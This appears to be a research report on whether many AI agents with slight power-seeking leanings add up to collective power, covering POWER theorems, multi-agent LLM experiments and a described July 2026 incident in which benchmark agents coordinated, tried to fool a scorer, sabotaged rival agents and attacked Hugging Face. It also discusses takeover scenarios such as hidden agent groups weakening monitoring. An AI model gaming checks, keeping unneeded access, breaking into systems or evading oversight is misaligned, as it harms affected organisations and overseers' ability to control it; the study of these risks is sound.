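An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers to rule that outcome out, while an agent that wants only one outcome prefers to make it more likely. Neither position offers more power in general, so predicting the choice requires knowing something about the agent's goals. This is common in practice, because most real choices close off some possibilities and open others.

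Whether to keep or cancel an unused access token is one of the choices that Tarsney's framework can rank, at least if keeping the token has no downside. The agent can always ignore the token, so keeping it offers every lottery that cancelling does and possibly more. Suppose the token would help with only 2% of possible goals. Agents with those goals keep it, and the other 98% are indifferent and choose at random. A random agent then has a 0.02 + 0.98/2, or 51%, chance of keeping the token.

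In this example, a tiny difference in effort or a slight preference can affect that figure far more than the number of goals the token would serve. If cancelling takes slightly more effort than doing nothing, all the otherwise indifferent agents keep the token too, and the chance rises to 100%. If the agents slightly prefer to clean up after themselves, all the otherwise indifferent ones cancel it, and the chance falls to 2% or less.

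## Extending the theorems to many weak optimizers

If ten million agents each have a 51% chance of keeping a token they don't need, and they choose independently, about 5.1 million will keep it, give or take a few thousand. Without the slight lean, about 5 million would. The large population makes this difference almost certain, but it is still only one percentage point. Majority votes are an exception because they amplify the lean. If 10,001 independent voters each have a 51% chance of choosing one side, that side wins about 98% of the time.

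Real agents are unlikely to be independent. Most are copies of a few models, and copies probably share whatever goals their training gave them. A theorem about one agent doesn't account for such shared goals, for possible competition among agents or with people, or for what agents usually have to give up to gain power.

### How the spread of goals affects the total

Thorstad suggests that Turner and colleagues' result is most naturally read to mean that a developer who trained many such agents should expect many of them to avoid shutdown. Whether that follows depends on how goals are spread among the agents. The calculations in this part are original and use the simplified Pac-Man game, in which four of the six ways to assign utilities make an optimal agent stay alive.

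Suppose each of N optimal agents independently receives one of the six assignments, all equally likely. On average, 2N/3 of them stay alive. Now suppose all N are copies that share one assignment, drawn at random. The average is still 2N/3, but the actual number is N with probability 2/3 and zero otherwise. The variance is 2N/9 in the first case and 2N²/9 in the second.

The number of separately drawn goals therefore matters more than the number of agents. If m such goals are each shared by an equal part of the population, the standard deviation of the share of agents that stay alive is √(2/(9m)).

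| Separately drawn goals | Chance that every agent stays alive | Chance that none does | Standard deviation of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 47 percentage points |
| 3 | 30% | 4% | 27 percentage points |
| 10 | 1.7% | 0.002% | 15 percentage points |
| 10 million | Practically zero | Practically zero | 0.015 percentage points |

Ten competing models might be less varied than the table suggests, because developers train on similar data for similar uses. If any two agents' choices have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation stays at about 15 points no matter how many agents there are.

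A population of agents with varied goals would produce a steady amount of power-seeking that people could measure and plan for. The amount is harder to predict when the agents are copies of one another, but testing one copy reveals a lot about the rest.

Weak optimizers make the outcome less extreme. Suppose ten million agents share an assignment that gives death the highest utility. If they are optimal, none stays alive. If they are Boltzmann agents, which usually but not always pick better outcomes, about 67,000 stay alive at a temperature of 1 and 3.3 million at a temperature of 5. When death has the lowest utility, all the optimal agents stay alive, but only 91% of the Boltzmann agents do at a temperature of 5. Weak optimization therefore reduces the harm from a bad goal but also the benefit of a good one, such as a goal that favours shutdown.

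Training also makes some goals likelier than others, which is central to Thorstad's objection to counting permutations. The theorem can tolerate a limited amount of this. Suppose n times as many assignments favour staying alive as favour death, and training makes some assignments up to k times as likely as others. In the worst case, the likelier ones are exactly those that favour death. An optimal agent then stays alive with a probability of at least

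n / (n + k)

In the Pac-Man game, n is 2, so the guarantee falls from two thirds to a half when k is 2, and to a sixth when k is 10. With 999 ways to stay alive and one way to die, the guarantee is still 99% when k is 10. Thorstad's example of the old lady is a case where k is very large, because a decent person is far more likely to value helping her than robbing her. The disagreement is partly about how large k is for trained models, which nobody has measured.

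### When one agent's gain is another's loss

Power need not be scarce. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings but would defer to anyone who suggested something else. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and none has it at the others' expense. Once people want different things and stop deferring, one person has the power to get an outcome only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney leaves open exactly when gaining power means taking it from someone else.

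Jacob Stavrianos, working with Alexander Turner, answered part of that question by extending POWER to games with several players. Each player receives a goal at random and chooses an action without seeing what the others choose. Its reward depends on its goal and on everyone's actions. A player's POWER is the most it could expect to earn, averaged over its possible goals, if the other players kept to their current strategies:

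POWER(i, σ) = E[max f(t, a, σ₋ᵢ)]

Here t is player i's goal, a is its action, σ₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies, and f is the expected reward. The maximum is over actions and the average is over goals. For example, someone working on a team project has high POWER if the rest of the team would do whatever helps, and low POWER if they would sabotage the work.

The main result is that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c, the players' POWERs add up to at least c. They add up to exactly c only in a Nash equilibrium, where every player is already doing as well as it can against the others. This is because a player's best available reward is never lower than what its current strategy earns. The current rewards add up to c, so the best available ones add up to at least c, and the two totals are equal only if no player could do better.

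In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point if the coins match, and the other wins it if they differ, so c is 1. If both always show heads, the first player wins and has a POWER of 1. The second also has a POWER of 1, because it could win by switching to tails. If both choose at random, neither can win more than half the time, so their POWERs add up to 1.

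POWER is less scarce among weak players, because each could exploit the others' mistakes, and it becomes scarcer as they improve. A player's POWER depends on the others' strategies and not on its own, so a player that improves can reduce the others' POWER without raising its own. If the first player starts to choose at random while the second keeps showing heads, the second player's POWER falls from 1 to 1/2 and the first player's stays at 1.

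People who deal with AI agents could similarly lose power because the agents became more competent, without any increase in their instrumental tendencies. A purchasing agent that accepts any price leaves its suppliers with a lot of power. A better negotiator takes that power away, even if its goals are the same.

The result covers a single round of play and fully opposed interests. Stavrianos suspects that the players' total POWER is highest when they all have the same rewards, but did not prove it. A follow-up, *Game-theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, considers several measures of alignment that might connect these two extremes, including the covariance of the players' utilities, and proposes one based on how well a player's interests agree with everyone's total welfare. The general relationship between alignment and scarcity remains an open question. Most dealings between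 agents and people lie between the extremes. For example, an agent and a person may compete for the same computing budget but both benefit from the work it pays for.

### A fast-learning AI beside a human

A three-part study by Harris and Suo (2022), *Instrumental convergence*, examined one case in between, in which two agents have unrelated goals. The agents, one representing a human and the other an AI system, move around a grid. The human learns first, finding the best policy for each of many random reward functions while the AI moves at random. The researchers then freeze the human's policies, and the AI learns the best response to each under its own random rewards. Freezing the policies represents an AI that learns so fast that people seem not to change.

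Each agent's POWER in a given pair of positions is the reward it can expect from there, averaged over both agents' goals. The AI follows the best available policy, but the human does not, because it learned its policy before the AI began to respond to it.

Harris and Suo then calculate the correlation between the two agents' POWERs across all pairs of positions, as a measure of instrumental alignment. If the correlation is 1, the positions that give the human more POWER also give the AI more. If it is negative, positions that give one agent more POWER tend to give the other less.

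On a grid of nine cells, the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's was 1 when their rewards were identical and about −0.5 when their rewards were unrelated. The researchers call the negative correlation instrumental misalignment by default. The human had less POWER when the AI stood in the centre, where it had more options, while the AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human stood. The POWER correlation rose to zero when the correlation between the rewards reached about 0.2, though that threshold depends on how the researchers blended identical and unrelated rewards.

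They repeated the experiment in a maze of 31 cells with unrelated goals. They varied how much the agents cared about the future, and whether both could occupy the same cell:

| | Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents cannot share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

Banning shared cells had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. Short-sighted agents got in each other's way when they were close together, so both had less POWER there, and this common interest in staying apart made the correlation less negative. With far-sighted agents, the AI had its highest POWER when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was close enough to block the exit. This effect appeared quite suddenly as γ rose above 0.9. Harris added in a comment that the AI valued being able to block the human but still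 preferred keeping its own options open to actually doing so.

Agents with unrelated goals compete even when they can walk through each other, because each has a random reward for every pair of positions, so its reward depends on the other agent's position as well as its own. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position and they could share cells, neither agent's POWER would depend on the other's position, and the correlation would be zero. Agents therefore compete by default only if their goals involve each other or their environment makes them get in each other's way.

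A leftover access token often involves neither. The agent that keeps it may be indifferent to what the database's owner does, and the owner can go on using the database. A shared computing budget is more like the maze, and so is an attempt to cancel the token when the agent has a use for it.

The correlation also doesn't measure how much power anyone loses. With a short-sighted human in the maze with shared cells, the correlation was −0.54, but at one position the human's POWER was only 4% lower when the AI was at a junction with more options (0.653) than when it was in a corridor (0.680). Real people can also adapt to what an AI system does, which the frozen human cannot. Harris and Suo call their findings existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, and say they fall far short of a comprehensive study.

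### Whether rivalry among AI agents protects people

The maze has only one AI. With many, people need not keep what the agents may lose by competing with each other, as a standard economic model of contests developed by Gordon Tullock shows. In the model, competitors spend resources to win shares of a prize worth 1, and each receives a share proportional to its spending. With n equal competitors, each wins 1/n of the prize and spends (n − 1)/n² in equilibrium, so it keeps 1/n² after subtracting what it spent. The table applies this model to people and AI agents.

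| | One person and one AI agent | One person and nine AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| The person's part of the prize | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| What the person keeps after costs | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| What all the AI agents keep after costs | 0.25 | 0.09 |

With nine agents instead of one, the agents' combined gain falls by almost two thirds, but the person's gain falls by 96%. The contestants use up most of the prize competing for it. Rivalry can therefore cancel much of what AI agents gain and still leave people worse off, so the agents' total gain may greatly understate people's loss.

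Rivalry between agents tends to hurt people when the agents can take things without consent, but it helps people when agents need their consent, as they do when selling a service. Suppose a job is worth $10 to a buyer and costs an agent $2 to do. A single agent could charge almost $10. Two competing agents would bid the price down to around $2, and the buyer would gain about $8.

Even agents that serve their own principals well can reduce other people's power. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to arrange their work. The assistant can do this without wanting the rooms for itself or knowing that anyone else needs them.

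They prove a theorem about small losses of this kind. It measures a person's influence by how much information their actions carry about what happens next. It compares a trained assistant with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, and considers actions that raise the user's influence while lowering a bystander's by at least δ. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions, added up over time with later actions counting for less. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does. If

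ηδ > ε

then the bystander ends up with less influence than under the reference assistant. If η is 1,000 and each action costs the bystander at least 0.01 units, for example, the losses come to at least 10 units, and the bystander is worse off unless the gains elsewhere could reach 10.

Of these theorems, this one comes closest to showing that slight effects add up, but it largely assumes the result. It proves that losses dominate if they are larger than the gains, but doesn't establish how often they are. The researchers studied that question in simulated grids where an assistant could move boxes that blocked people's paths. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of randomly generated grids. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, and more capable assistants did not always do more damage.

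The study has one assistant, one user and one bystander, but a simple extension shows what could happen with more. Suppose 21 colleagues each have an assistant that gives its user 1 unit of influence and takes 0.06 units from each of the other 20 colleagues. Each colleague gains 1 unit and loses 1.2, so all of them end up worse off, even if no assistant gains any power of its own. Nobody has a reason to stop using their assistant, because they would lose the unit it gives them and the other assistants would still take 1.2.

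### How poor odds and costs limit the amount

The theorems about one agent mostly show that it will tend to seek power, not how much power it will pursue when doing so is risky or requires sacrifices. Tarsney finds instrumental convergence most predictive for agents that might gain near-absolute power, which would appeal to an agent with nearly any goal. In a complex world with many powerful parties, even the strongest can't hope for that much power. Seeking power in such a world usually carries great risks and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. Instrumental convergence may then be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do.

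Tarsney also notes that one could calculate how likely an agent is to seek power by assuming that each outcome's utility is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The following calculation, which is original, does this for a risky attempt. An agent can accept one outcome for certain or make a bid for power. If the bid succeeds, which has a probability of q, the agent can choose between that outcome and m others. If it fails, the agent gets a utility of 0. The probability that the agent makes the bid is

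q × m / (m + 1)

With a 1% chance of success and nine other outcomes to choose from, 0.9% of agents make the bid. With unlimited outcomes, the figure rises only to 1%. The agent's chance of success therefore matters far more than how much power it would gain, at least when failure is this bad.

Among ten million such agents, 90,000 would make the bid and about 900 would succeed. Halving the chance of success would halve the number of bids and cut the number of successes to a quarter. Agents with poor odds would thus mostly fail, and their failures would warn people that something was wrong.

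But weak optimizers might misjudge their odds. If the agents believed they had a 10% chance when they really had 1%, about 900,000 would make the bid and 9,000 would succeed. So being bad at decisions can lead to more power-seeking as well as less.

At the other extreme, keeping an unused token risks almost nothing but also gives the agent very little. The argument that ordinary agents will converge is therefore strongest when little is at stake.

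*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) presents an economic model in which gaining power uses resources. The model ranks people by strength, and anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI system starts at the bottom and can spend resources to become stronger. It takes everything if, at every level, the next person's resources are worth more than what it must spend to become strong enough to take them, and if it gets enough from weaker people to make each further step.

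To see how much the cost matters, suppose everyone owns the same amount, the total is 1, and reaching the strength of the person a fraction y of the way up costs ky². An AI that always wants more then stops at these points:

| Cost factor, k | Part of all resources it takes | What it keeps after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 5% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 60% |

The AI's goal is the same in all three rows, so knowing that it wants power is little help in predicting how much it will take. Gaining power could also become easier as the population grows, since copies can share methods. Once one agent has worked out how to obtain some kind of access, others can do the same with almost no effort.

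Gans argues that an advanced AI might avoid seeking power for another reason. If it could gain power only by creating a second AI that specialised in doing so, the second AI could also take the first one's resources. The first AI would face the same control problem that people face, so it would not create the second. But this reasoning only restrains an AI that understands the danger. A weak optimizer might create the second AI anyway because it would help with the task.

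### What a theorem about populations would need

A useful theorem would start from a particular population of agents and conclude that people lose at least a certain amount of power. It would need five ingredients:

| Ingredient | Closest existing work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How goals are distributed | Turner and Tadepalli count the settings that favour each side | How likely training makes each setting |
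| How well agents decide | The same theorem covers several kinds of imperfect agent | The errors that real agents make, and whether copies make the same ones |
| What power costs | Gans gives a cost for each level of strength | Measured costs, and more than one AI competing for power |
| How agents affect each other and people | Stavrianos covers constant-sum games, and Harris and Suo one AI beside one human | Many AI agents with mixed interests, and people who adapt |
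| How much power people have left | Heitzig and Potham define a measure for a whole population of people | More than one AI system, and a realistic model of the world |

No theorem published in 2025 or 2026 combines all five. Tarsney clarifies when an agent with unknown goals will prefer more power, but leaves questions about costs and rivalry unresolved. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues give a measure of a bystander's loss and a condition under which small losses outweigh gains, but their bystander follows fixed rules and their assistant has no rivals.

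Heitzig and Potham come closest to supplying the last ingredient. Their measure can account for people's limited rationality and for what people expect from one another. This matters because someone may formally keep an option but no longer know how to use it. People in the model can also respond to the AI system's past actions. Applying the measure to millions of agents would require replacing that single system with a description of how all the agents behave together. Experiments with groups of language models could supply some of the data.

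A modest start would be to add a second AI to Harris and Suo's maze and make both AIs Boltzmann agents instead of optimal ones. If the AIs got in each other's way and the human's POWER rose, rivalry between AIs would be offsetting some of the human's loss. If the human's POWER fell further, each additional agent would be adding to that loss, even if the AIs gained nothing.

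## When separate holdings become collective power

Suppose a million AI agents, each working for a different company, each keep one database token they no longer need. Between them they can open a million databases, but no agent can open more than one, none knows what the others have, and nobody can direct them all. They have no collective control over the databases, much as a million people who each have a spare key to a neighbour's house have no collective control over the houses.

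Separate holdings could still count as collective power in any of three ways:

1. The agents coordinate. They tell one another what they have and use it for a common plan.
2. The agents act alike without coordinating. Suppose copies of one model do the purchasing for a third of all small companies, and each copy slightly prefers suppliers that let it keep its login. Suppliers would probably change their systems to suit, as they would for a single customer of that size.
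3. People have no say, whichever agents prevail. The agents may be rivals with no common aim, but if only AI systems are strong enough to compete, people lose control whoever wins.

Concentration among agents, such as that on Moltbook, is not enough by itself, because it may only move holdings from one agent to another.

### Many AI systems and no single ruler

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith argues that people could permanently lose power even if many AI systems of similar ability compete and cooperate in complicated ways. Discussions of catastrophic risk from AI often assume a narrower danger, in which one system comes to dominate the world. He compares people's position to that of chimpanzees, which have very little power relative to humans even though no single person or institution rules the world.

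Carlsmith thinks the human position would be "tenuous" if nearly all of the most capable systems were seeking power in ways people did not intend, and if those systems drove and controlled most scientific, technological and economic growth. Neither condition requires the systems to cooperate. He also argues that unintended power-seeking by many uncoordinated systems can add up to a catastrophe not caused by any single system or any single decision to use one.

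Elsewhere Carlsmith lists weaknesses in comparisons of this kind. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring control. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they build AI systems and what they let those systems do.

Another difference is that AI agents work for people, whereas humans don't work for chimpanzees. Suppose AI agents ran most of the economy, but each was loyal to its own principal. When two agents competed for a contract, one of their principals would win it. Power might become much more unequal among people, but it would stay with people, as it does when both sides in a lawsuit leave the arguing to lawyers. On this objection, the size of the agents' holdings is poor evidence of AI power, because power depends on whose instructions the agents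 follow.

The objection works well against an argument from numbers alone. It is less decisive against slight tendencies, because an agent with a slight tendency to keep things is slightly disloyal. If the lapses are scattered, principals keep nearly everything for a long time. In the earlier example, agents that managed all investments and secretly kept a hundredth of the returns needed about 350 years to halve people's share. But copies of one model might all disobey their instructions in the same situation, such as a recall of that model, so agents that were loyal 99% of the time could fail all their principals at once.

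Carlsmith expects people to use trustworthy AI systems to detect and limit untrustworthy ones. But he thinks that copies of one system might coordinate better than human groups do, and that systems with quite different objectives might work together against people. Experiments can help determine whether agents keep their individual dispositions in a group.

### Whether a group follows its members' leanings

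Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied this with a simple game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026). Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, such as "man" or "woman". Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. An agent remembers only its last five encounters and isn't told that it belongs to a larger group.

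Running a language model for every move in a large population would cost too much. The researchers therefore recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories. They then used these probabilities to simulate populations and confirmed that the results closely matched direct runs of the models.

The experiments tested eleven word pairs in groups of 24 agents, with 1,000 runs for each. Some groups strengthened a preference that individual agents already had. Others developed a strong preference when the individual agents had none, or settled on the word that agents disfavoured individually. Agents running on Llama, for instance, preferred "straight" to "gay" on their own, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Groups running on different models also settled on different words when their agents had nearly the same individual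 leanings. Given "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his".

Larger groups were more predictable. As GPT populations grew, the proportion of runs that ended in agreement on "African" rather than "White" rose from 63% to 100%. A few chance matches at the start can decide the result in a small group, but they cancel out in a large one, where the result depends on how agents respond to their recent partners. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

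In the university's announcement of the study, Quadir reports that the simulations included up to a million agents. He also notes two limits the researchers place on their claims. They use "misalignment" to mean a mismatch between what individual agents prefer and what the group settles on, not a departure from human values, and every population consisted of copies of one model.

The game also rewards agents for agreeing, whereas an agent that keeps an old token gains nothing extra when other agents keep theirs. These results would therefore apply more directly to choices where matching others is useful, such as which protocol to use.

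Agents may conform even when nobody pays them to. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, put 50 agents with the same model into a group and gave them two opposing opinions, A and B. At each step, one agent saw what all the others currently supported and then stated its own choice. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted nearly all the results. The probability that an agent chooses A is

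P = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if everyone supports B to 1 if everyone supports A. The model's own leaning is h, and β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1.

This formula can show how conformity would affect a slight tendency to keep tokens. In this example, A is keeping a token, B is returning it, and an agent in an evenly divided group has a 51% chance of keeping its token. The following figures, calculated for this report, show where a large group would settle.

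| Strength of conformity, β | Agents that keep their token |
|---|---|
| 0 (agents ignore one another) | 51% |
| 0.5 | 52% |
| 0.9 | 59% |
| 2 | 98% or 2%, depending on the start |

In the last row, 98% of the agents end up keeping their tokens if more than 49% keep them at the start, and 2% do if fewer keep them at the start. Strong conformity can therefore make a slight tendency to keep tokens nearly unanimous, or almost eliminate it.

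De Marzo and colleagues found that groups can often get stuck on an opinion their members would not otherwise choose. This was possible for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. In one test, they took a group of 50 agents, added 35 that always supported the same opinion, then removed those 35. The group switched to that opinion and stayed there, although no agent remembered the ones that had been added. Deleting the agents' memory files would not undo a change like this, because each agent is responding to what the others are doing now.

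The paper's abstract describes such attackers as "small numbers of adversarial agents", but 35 attackers alongside 50 other agents is not a small number. With a different pair of opinions, even 225 attackers had no lasting effect. Conformity also requires agents to see what others do. An agent that moves one company's records usually doesn't know what other agents do with their tokens, so for now the top row of the table is probably closest to ordinary use.

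### Communities of agents that value power

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a struggle over resources than experiments in which agents choose between words or opinions. It simulated a community of 25 residents, all running on GPT-4o. Each day the residents chose one of three factories to work at and shared its output. Residents died if they could not consume about one unit of resources a day. They could also send messages, give resources away or attack one another. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or weaken one of ten human values, such as benevolence or power, in anywhere from none to all of the residents.

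Communities collapsed quickly when all residents had weakened benevolence, and the population stayed low when all of them had a strengthened desire for power. In both cases, the harm jumped at a threshold instead of growing steadily with the number of residents affected. The threshold was about 25% of residents for weakened benevolence and about 75% for a strengthened desire for power. If real populations behaved like this, multiplying the effect of one power-seeking agent by the number of such agents would overestimate their combined effect below the threshold and underestimate it above.

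Another model, GPT-5, read the logs and labelled seven kinds of behaviour, including power-seeking, betrayal and deception. Strengthening the desire for power correlated with more betrayal and deception (0.87 each). It also correlated with more cooperation (0.67), possibly because an attack is safer with allies. One resident wrote to another, "Join forces with me for a guaranteed attack." But a score that subtracted betrayal from cooperation fell from 0.9 to 0.7.

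In these communities, a strong desire for power mostly left agents with less in total because fewer of them survived, although output per resident rose. But weakening that desire did not make the community safe either, because the gap between its stable population and the level below which it would collapse shrank from 19.0 residents to 11.2.

The study is limited evidence about slight tendencies because the prompts were meant to shift values noticeably, food was scarce, and no institution restrained the agents. Zhang and colleagues also warn that GPT-5 may share biases with the agents it labelled, and that its labels do not establish what the agents intended. The simulation had no human residents, so it could not show power passing from people to AI.

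### Agents that can interfere with one another's work

Agents can also reduce the total by damaging other agents' work. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, gave each of two agents running the same model its own software release to finish before a deadline. The system let either agent cancel or restart the other's work, but each agent's written assignment covered only its own. Kanchi varied whether the agents' rewards depended on beating each other, whether a list of possible actions included interfering with the other agent, and whether the list stated what that interference would achieve.

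Three models each did 52 runs in every combination. No model interfered when the list omitted interference, even though the tool for it was still available. The table shows how many runs out of 52 had interference when the list included it.

| Reward | Consequence stated? | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result only | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result only | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
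| Result relative to the other agent | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Result relative to the other agent | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The reward formula made interference attractive. An agent with a relative reward received 50 points plus half the difference between its own score and the other agent's. If it was going to score 0 and the other agent 100, its reward would be 0. By ruining the other agent's release, it could bring both scores to 0 and receive 50, but the pair would then have no finished release instead of one. In 88% of the cases of interference, the agent mentioned the reward formula or its relative position in its reasoning.

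Kanchi also tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, which never interfered in 100 runs across this setting and a second one. They declined mostly because interference would be harmful or unfair, and much less often because the work belonged to another agent. Most individual tests had only ten runs, and Opus 5.5 showed signs of recognising that it was being tested.

In the second setting, two agents each had to resolve a security incident, and there was enough time for both to finish. Both finished in only 16 of 40 runs with Sonnet 4.5 and 21 of 40 with DeepSeek. When software blocked every action outside an agent's assignment, both finished in all 40 runs with each model. Agents could still exaggerate the severity of their own incidents to get ahead in the queue, since this was within their assignment.

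Kanchi studied only pairs of agents and left open whether larger groups would form coalitions. The pairs show that broad permissions don't necessarily make agents allies. When one agent gains from another's failure, wide access lets them undo each other's work, much as rivals in the earlier contest model used up most of the prize competing for it.

### The July 2026 incident

Agents behaved very differently when they had a common obstacle. In July 2026 OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 joined an attack on Hugging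 Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

The agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that an unnoticed fault in the benchmark had made impossible. The group soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But the agents wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained those answers, so they tried to fool it. OpenAI's version made no such check.

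Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so at least partly to learn about this scorer. METR had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping other agents. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the classifications in detail.

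The agents divided up the work. One of them issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 sampled agents had received work traceable to it. An agent that was running out of budget passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more budget. Of the 533 agents already in contact when the attack began, more than 90% joined. METR judges that the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

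Agents whose only aim is to pass a test can act together on a large scale if they face the same obstacle and can share what they find. No agent in this incident needed to want power over people. Such a group can also form quickly. More than 50 agents had joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message.

The attack is much weaker evidence that agents accumulate power over time, because their joint access to Hugging Face lasted only days. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators. METR thinks something outside the agents ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day, and the stolen credentials stopped working.

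The behaviour was harder to remove than the access. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, but agents in a new round of tests had created new ones by 8 July. These agents had none of the earlier messages, but they ran on similar models and were in a similar situation. METR's investigation covered events up to 13 July, and OpenAI has said that agents continued to compromise its own systems after that date. The events at Hugging Face therefore do not show how long the agents could have kept that access.

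The incident also involved unusual agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. The short summary version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes only about 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Whether the agents were only trying to pass

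People have interpreted the investigators' findings very differently. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), who took part in the investigation, compares the incident with known cases of cheating by AI models six months earlier. The incident feels to Cotra more than halfway from those cases to a full AI takeover. Cotra expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company. Such a group could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring.

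A commenter on the same post doubts that "rogue agency" is the best description, suggesting that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that it communicated, hid information and influenced the evaluator because this helped. In the terms used earlier, that would be task drive, not a general instrumental tendency.

Much of the evidence fits the sceptical reading. The agents were mainly motivated by the score, and their attempts to alter their records were aimed at the scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people. The agent that had issued so many assignments hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the benchmark, and seemed to lose interest in the attack when the agents it had assigned found no sign of a connection. An agent that valued access for its own sake would have had a reason to continue.

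The agents' willingness to help one another is harder to explain by their drive to finish their tasks. Some risked or ended their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer, and METR noticed no agents that took from the group while avoiding shared work. But several of the agents that took these risks had already seen the answers and thought the scorer would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose. Others shared findings with no apparent benefit to themselves, which the drive to finish tasks does not explain alone.

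The sceptical reading is probably right about what started the incident, but it offers limited reassurance about collective power. It implies that agents will stop cooperating once their tasks end or the obstacle disappears, but agents with standing instructions, such as to keep a company's costs low, would not reach that point. However, it also suggests practical remedies that do not require changing agents' goals, such as removing impossible tasks and properly separating agents that should work alone.

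### When a group has more than the sum of its parts

Sharing makes the most difference when a goal requires several things that different agents have. Suppose getting into a system takes three separate discoveries, and each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of making each one. If the agents work alone, the chance that any of them makes all three is about one in a million. If they share everything, each discovery can come from any agent, and the chance that the group gets all three is about 25%. These figures assume that the agents' chances are independent. Copies of one model may make and miss the same discoveries, which would make sharing less valuable.

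Sharing adds less to a group's power when its members' holdings overlap. If one agent gives a token to 700 others, 701 agents can open the same database, but cancelling that token shuts them all out. Large-scale coordination is also easy to notice. METR reports that heavy traffic from agents caused an outage at OpenAI on 4 July, which led to a security investigation the next day. A group can therefore both gain and lose access faster than its members would separately.

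Group effects increase agents' total power when agents can communicate, benefit from one another's success and hold different pieces of what they need, and reduce it when agents compete for a fixed reward or can gain by damaging one another's work. Conformity can do either, depending on which behaviour is already common. Most agents with leftover tokens presumably work on unrelated tasks and cannot see one another. In that case, the simple sum, adjusted for overlap, is a reasonable estimate of what they hold. It could become a serious underestimate if many copies of one model gained a shared communication channel and a shared reason to use it.

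## How much control people hand over without any such tendency

A company that lets an AI agent choose its suppliers probably gives up more control through that one choice than it would lose through years of forgotten access tokens. The agent doesn't need to seek power, because the company hands it the decision. If enough companies, governments and individuals did the same, AI systems could end up making most important decisions, even if every system gave back all the access it should.

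### Why institutions might stop serving people

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) warned that such systems could weaken people's collective power to make decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how this loss could become permanent "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI.

Kulveit and colleagues start with why economies, cultures and states serve people at all, however imperfectly. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems need people. Employers need workers, so they pay wages, and workers spend the money on things they want. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP (the value of everything the country produces) for over a century, and consumer spending is around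 70%. Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of this dependence is easy to miss because nobody has seen an economy without it.

Suppose AI systems can do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision falls behind one that doesn't, so competition favours handing over decisions as well as tasks. Workers who lose their jobs can no longer threaten to strike, and without wages they lose much of their influence as consumers. The economy might still grow quickly, but more and more of its output might serve purposes that people neither chose nor understand.

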